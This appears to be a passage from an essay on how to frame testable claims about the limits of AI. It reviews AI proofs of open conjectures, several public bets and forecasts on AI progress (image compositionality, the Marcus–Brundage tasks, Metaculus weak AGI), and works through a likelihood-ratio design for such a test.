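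Failures on this test are hard to interpret. Every mathematician who has tried these problems has failed too, so a model's failure can't show that it falls short of people. Some of the conjectures may even be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. A model may also find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. But referees have to mark those answers by hand, and some of their judgments are subjective.

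The September failures soon looked less permanent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI can then compare models on problems that were still open when their training data ended, but the set gets smaller each time.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved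 Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the statement needs its own check because Lean can't check whether a theorem is the famous problem or merely resembles it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but he directed the work and built on an approach from 1969. The proof is a much greater result than Astra's, but this human contribution makes it weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

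These successes refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data, as long as Astra and Claude count as language models. They don't refute the claim that models only recombine known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often recombine known ideas, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Human mathematicians also recombine ideas, so a sceptic who relies on this claim would have to say what else people do.

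Astra's results also count against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, at least where a model can check its work. Astra spent about 15 hours on each of its two official solutions and still finished with an error-free proof. But it had Lean to reject its errors, along with a computer algebra system and a library of papers. Kambhampati's group could count this as a model plus a verifier, a combination they always expected to work. The results don't test LeCun's claim that text can't teach a machine how the physical world behaves, because none of the 68 conjectures requires that knowledge.

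## Bets, dated forecasts and how to write a testable claim

People can argue for years about what a test result shows if nobody said beforehand which result would count. Those who bet on a result have to agree on this first, or they won't know who pays. Sceptics and optimists have made several bets and dated forecasts about AI since 2022, and some now have an outcome.

### A bet about five pictures

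In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, was good at matching the mood of a description but bad at compositionality, the ability to build a whole from known parts and the relations between them. When Scott Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, he got the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. He wrote on his blog that a slightly better language model would probably fix most such problems within months.

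A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought such programs failed because they had no internal model of the world, and he called this "the very heart of the issue". Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", which means as hard as building a general intelligence. He offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to turn the disagreement into a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog, gives the terms they agreed. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image model of the day five descriptions:

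- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

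The model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions. It would pass a description if at least one picture was right in every detail. If it passed at least three descriptions, Vitor would owe Alexander $100, and otherwise Alexander would owe Vitor $100. The essayist Gwern would rule on any disagreement.

DALL-E 2 failed all five. Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. He judged that another Google model, Parti, had passed on two scenes. Parti also drew a third correctly, but in its eleventh picture, one past the limit of ten.

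Many readers thought Alexander had marked Imagen too generously. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five over the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The team also asked people who hadn't seen the descriptions to guess the wording from the pictures, and none mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Surge AI gave Imagen one pass out of five, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

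In January 2024 Surge AI tested two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Midjourney got all 50 of its pictures wrong. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten pictures and the farmer in two of ten, but got the other three scenes wrong every time.

| Date | Best model tested | Descriptions passed (of 5) | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
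| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's conduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* reports that Alexander had slightly changed the terms, claimed victory, taken the claim back and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised.

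The bet was easier to win than it looks. A model that drew each scene correctly in only one picture out of ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten pictures right. Its chance of passing at least three of the five descriptions, and so winning the bet, would be about 77%. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, getting all five scenes right on the first try.

Vitor's reasoning had led him to a false prediction. If drawing these scenes were as hard as building a general intelligence, GPT-4o would have to be a general intelligence, and neither man thought it was. Vitor could say that drawing five pictures is not what he meant by truly solving the problem, but he had accepted them as the test.

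In 2022, Alexander counted Imagen's pictures as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. The result is weaker evidence for that broader view, because the bet allowed an image model of any design, and the design changed. OpenAI has described DALL-E as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, like a language model. The bet therefore doesn't show whether a larger DALL-E 2 would have passed.

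### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet. But in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected to the opening sentence of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that five successes on five published descriptions don't show mastery, especially as developers could have trained their models on those descriptions or similar ones.

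Marcus then tried new descriptions. He asked GPT-4o to put five characters on a stage, including a person with one arm, a three-headed bear and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus says he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He also reported a success, a picture of a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it. He judged GPT-4o much better than DALL-E 2.

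Alexander replied that his post had already dealt with nearly all of this. The post described a harder picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, which GPT-4o got wrong. He compared the failure to a person who hears a long request once and can't remember all of it, and he expected it to disappear once models could draw one part at a time and check their work. He admitted he couldn't prove this. On contamination, he said anyone could easily show that GPT-4o succeeded on other descriptions about as difficult.

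A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tested ChatGPT on altered versions of Marcus's older examples. It correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks with a sphere on top, and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes when drawing a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Image models tend to draw every watch at ten past ten, probably because most photographs of watches show that time. The commenter then asked ChatGPT and Claude for code that draws a watch at 3:20. ChatGPT's code was wrong but no longer set the hands to ten past ten, and Claude's was almost perfect. So at least some of these failures probably come from how the models draw rather than how they understand the request.

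Marcus is right that a few successes on published descriptions don't establish a general ability. But he went looking for failures, so we can't estimate the model's success rate from his examples, or from Alexander's five. To measure it, somebody would have to draw new descriptions at random from a pool that both men had accepted.

Marcus ended by predicting that such failures would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027", and he offered to bet on it. He explained this dated forecast with a limit claim, attributing the persistence of the failures to "limitations inherent in LLMs".

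### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus already had a larger bet running with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published it on 30 December 2024 as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

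A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must assess whether each task could be done with modest resources, even if no company has tried it. The suggested figures are about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Using ten entirely separate systems doesn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

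At these odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's place would need to be more than 91% sure of winning, because he risks ten dollars to gain one. One in Marcus's place would expect to profit if he gave AI any chance below 91%, so Marcus's acceptance is weak evidence of what he expects, and both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity and their reputations are at stake. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

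No ruling by the judges has appeared, so for now there is only indirect evidence about each task. For programming, the bet requires reliably bug-free code. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, AI agents have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), though not perfectly. Either job would take a person weeks or months. On 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least sometimes on 14 but reliably on only four. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would complete easily checked programming jobs worth years of human work about half the time, but would be 90% reliable only on jobs of hours or days.

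In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus still described making things up as a weakness of machines and prize-worthy writing as something only the smartest people can do.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and describe it without inventing anything | AI tools answer questions about videos, but how accurately they would do so for an unseen film is unclear |
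| Answer questions about a new novel | In January 2025, forecasters gave a 99% chance of success before 2030 |
| Write biographies and obituaries without false claims | Marcus still considers invented facts a weakness |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness, but those games are small and simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | The same weakness applies |
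| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents write far larger programs, with bugs |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No known success |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | No known success |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | AI systems have helped to write new mathematical proofs, but no discovery on this scale with so little human help is known |
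| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Astra writes new proofs in this form, but no result on the agreed test is known |

Marcus and Brundage agreed on a strict test for the last task. After a mathematician raised concerns about the original wording, they limited it to proofs that rely on theorems in existing computer libraries, and required success on 20 papers out of 20. A system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would have only about a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It would need to convert almost 97% correctly to have an even chance.

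Without judges, people can't agree on how many of the tasks AI has done. At the start of 2025, Marcus, who devised most of the tasks, forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four that year. At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted the forecast as correct because no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". He was unsure whether any system had solved even one, so the judges will have a lot to decide.

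The bet covers AI systems of every kind, so its outcome can't settle whether LLMs have a limit. If a hybrid of a language model and symbolic software does eight of the tasks, Marcus loses, although he has recommended such hybrids for years. If every system fails, he wins, but someone who expected LLMs to succeed later, in 2029, would also have won by taking his side.

The bet also sets a bar that almost no human could reach. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks (the book, the screenplay, the discovery and the proofs) as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that did all six of the other tasks would still need to do two of these four to reach eight. If Marcus wins because AI can do only seven, that won't be evidence that AI is less general than an ordinary person.

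### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026 or, at different odds, before 2030. Three were high scores on MMLU, MATH and APPS, which test general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The others were a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run on hardware worth $1 billion (or with more than 10³⁰ operations), a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, and a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

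Two people accepted the offer, one betting $500 against $500 on 2026 and the other $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett said he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds he would profit on average if his chance of winning was above 25%. An offer to bet therefore doesn't show that someone believes the claim unless only a believer would accept the odds.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. By then Barnett had read the test questions and found them easier than he had assumed. He estimated that about 80% of the problems in MATH needed only simple calculation. The previous best score on MATH, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, so the low score was weak evidence of what larger models could do. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Barnett still believed he had been right about the dishes.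 The Olympiad gold came in July 2025, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The concession didn't settle the original disagreement. One reader told Barnett he should now accept the short timeline he had bet against. He declined, because he had always expected a large gap between high test scores and an AI that transforms the economy. His median date for that kind of AI had moved from about 2070 to 2047, a big change but still much later than the original post's 2025 to 2029. Neither side had written down what they would have to believe if they lost.

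Commenters also pointed out that a person who expects AI to end the world, or to make everyone rich, has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with this problem in their own bet by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky has to pay him back with a profit if the world is still here in 2030.

### A forecasting question that aged badly

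Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early wording of the question, lists four things that one system must do:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
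- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for instance, explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to stop people from combining four specialised programs.

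Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) cites the business professor Ethan Mollick as the source for the count that three of the four had reportedly happened by February 2026. He credited the Winograd schemas to GPT-3, the exam to GPT-4 and the Turing test to GPT-4.5, leaving only the game. The question requires a single model to do them all, though a later model could probably do these three. The limit of ten exams is a greater obstacle. Developers train on text from much of the web, which must contain more than ten SAT exams, so a model far better at mathematics than any student might not qualify.

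A model can therefore become much more capable without meeting the criteria, simply because nobody has asked it to play a forty-year-old game under the stated conditions. The Loebner criterion poses another difficulty, since Metaculus had to resolve a separate question about that medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent actively tries to expose the machine.

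Forecasts on the question partly reflect such details. One trader on the betting page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which used the Metaculus question, bet on "no" because of the game and the rule about a unified system. The median forecast on Metaculus was April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and October 2027 by the end of October. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although models had improved a great deal in the meantime. Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that general AI was getting further away.

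### What to settle in advance

Testing a limit claim requires settling eight things before the result comes in. The table compares the two bets, the 2022 offer and the Metaculus question on each one.

| | Image bet | Marcus and Brundage | Barnett and Besiroglu | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Any image model | Any AI system | Any AI system | Any single system |
| Target | 3 of 5 descriptions | 8 of 10 tasks | 2 of 7 milestones | 4 of 4 criteria |
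| Human baseline | None | From ordinary adults to Nobel laureates | For the robot, and for the Olympiad | A typical college-educated person |
| Fresh items | No, public for three years | New films, novels and games | Cheating and leaked questions excluded | Fewer than ten past exams in training |
| Budget | Ten pictures per description | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task | Limits for some milestones | 100 hours of play for the game |
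| Date | 1 June 2025 | End of 2027 | Start of 2026 or 2030 | None |
| Judge | Gwern | A panel both sides accept | Mostly published results | The question's author and two experts he picks |
| What the loser concedes | Not stated | Eight tasks are strong evidence of generality | Not stated | Not applicable |

None of the four specifies an architecture, so none of them tests a claim about LLMs. A sceptic who wants to test such a claim has to specify the architecture, ideally by the feature that supposedly causes the limit.

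Predictions are easier to grade when their targets are precise. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this forecast "False". It graded Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any single human "mostly false", and noted that the uneven abilities of current models made this hard to judge.

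A human baseline has to specify which people, since experts and ordinary adults differ enormously. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that researchers who agree to compare machines with humans still dispute which humans to use. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives a good example of a numerical baseline for an AI that watches chess games and decides whether a player has broken the rule that you must move a piece you touch. The AI has to be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules. It must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and, in unclear cases, give a reasonable justification more than 90% of the time.

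A testable claim should specify fresh test items, because older ones may have appeared in the model's training data. It should also set a budget for attempts, since more attempts raise the score, and for software and human help. One forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with only general-purpose software around it and no special training.

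A dated prediction can fail, even if its author then makes a new one. Musk's April 2024 forecast of superhuman AI didn't come true, as Marcus notes. In August 2026, Musk expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

The judge should have no stake in the result. Alexander marked Imagen's pictures himself and gave it three passes, while outside raters gave it one. Surge AI's guessing experiment suggests that having raters describe each picture before they see the prompt could reduce this bias. Independent experts can also be hard to find. The betting page on weak AGI left the decision to agreement among "industry experts", and one visitor refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased.

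Each side also has to say which beliefs it will give up, as Barnett's case shows, and it can only do so if the two sides expect different results. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The median forecasts for two difficult tests were almost exactly right, at 1.1 against an actual 1.13 for research engineering and 40% against 40.7% for FrontierMath. On professional cybersecurity tasks, the forecasters expected 62% and the models reached 82%. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later, so scores one year ahead were of little use for deciding between the two groups.

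### Marcus's prediction as a test

Marcus's forecast about compositional failures has a date, but he hasn't said how many failures would count as "easy to find" or who would decide. The numbers below are illustrative, and he has not endorsed them.

He found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. At two minutes per picture, he could have tried about 30 descriptions, so the model would have failed on about one in five. Suppose, then, that his claim implies a success rate of at most 80% at the end of 2027, and that the rival claim, that LLMs have no such limitation, implies 95%. A test could run as follows:

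- The system is a transformer that draws the picture itself, token by token, without calling other software.
- A picture is correct if it shows every object, property and relation in the description.
- Human illustrators get the same descriptions, and the testers drop any that the illustrators often get wrong or that can be read in two ways. (The cat in the top hat was one of these, since the man might be wearing the hat.)
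- After the developers have frozen the model, an outsider draws 100 descriptions at random from a large pool that both sides have approved.
- The model has one try at each.
- The test uses the best such model available to the public on 31 December 2027.
- Raters with no stake in the result describe the pictures before they see the descriptions.

Suppose the model gets 92 of the 100 right. The probability of exactly 92 successes at a success rate p is

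C × p⁹² × (1 − p)⁸

where C is the number of ways to choose which 92 descriptions succeed. C is the same for both claims, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

(0.95 / 0.80)⁹² × (0.05 / 0.20)⁸ ≈ 7,350,000 × 0.0000153 ≈ 112

This likelihood ratio means that 92 successes are about 112 times as probable at a success rate of 95% as at 80%. A rate below 80% would make the result even less probable, so 80% is the figure most favorable to Marcus.

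The probability that the rival claim is true depends on both the ratio and what a person believed before the test. Someone who was 80% sure of Marcus's claim gave it odds of 4 to 1. After the test, the odds are 112 to 4, or 28 to 1, in favour of the rival. The result doesn't show that the rate is 95%, because a rate of 90% would make 92 successes nearly twice as probable.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the descriptions leaked into the model's training data, and that a model with leaked descriptions would score like a 95% model even if Marcus were right about its real ability. The probability of exactly 92 successes is about 6.5% at a rate of 95% and 0.058% at a rate of 80%. If Marcus is right, the result could come about in two ways, and its total probability is

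0.9 × 0.058% + 0.1 × 6.5% ≈ 0.70%

The likelihood ratio is now 6.5 divided by 0.70, or about 9. The person who started with odds of 4 to 1 for Marcus's claim would end with odds of about 9 to 4 against it, or a probability of roughly 30% that it is true.

More successes would hardly help, because with a 10% chance of a leak the ratio cannot exceed 10. If the outsider's precautions reduce that chance to 1%, the same 92 successes give a ratio of about 53. For a test of this size, keeping the descriptions secret strengthens the evidence more than adding hundreds of new ones would.

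Without a leak, each extra success multiplies the ratio by 4.75, so the two sides can work out beforehand when each should concede:

| Correct out of 100 | Which claim the result favours | By about |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | The rival | 12,000 to 1 |
| 92 | The rival | 112 to 1 |
| 89 | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| 86 | Marcus's | 100 to 1 |
| 80 | Marcus's | 1,200,000 to 1 |

They might agree that Marcus concedes if the model scores 92 or more, that his opponent concedes if it scores 86 or fewer, and that they test it on another 100 descriptions if it scores anything in between. A model with a true rate of 95% would score at least 92 about 94% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 80% would score 86 or fewer about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent. If it fails whenever it has to count legs or heads, and many of the descriptions involve counting, the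 test provides less evidence than 100 independent descriptions would.

Marcus could object that he never predicted a failure rate on random descriptions. A model that succeeds on 95% of them may still have weak spots that an experienced critic can find in minutes. A different test is needed for that version of his claim: several critics get an hour each to find descriptions the model fails on, and human illustrators try the same descriptions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that many people can't draw a bicycle correctly, so critics would find human failures too, and the test should measure how many more they find in the model.

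Neither test checks the reason Marcus gave, that the limitations are inherent in LLMs. If the model scores 80, the cause may be its architecture or that its developers had little commercial reason to teach it about three-headed bears. Testers could give the same descriptions to a hybrid with the same budget, perhaps one in which a symbolic program plans the layout and checks the finished picture. If the hybrid scored 95, that would support Marcus's explanation. They could also test a series of models that differ only in size. If the failure rate fell steadily as the models got larger, the failures at the end of 2027 would be poor evidence of an inherent limit, even though Marcus's forecast had come true.
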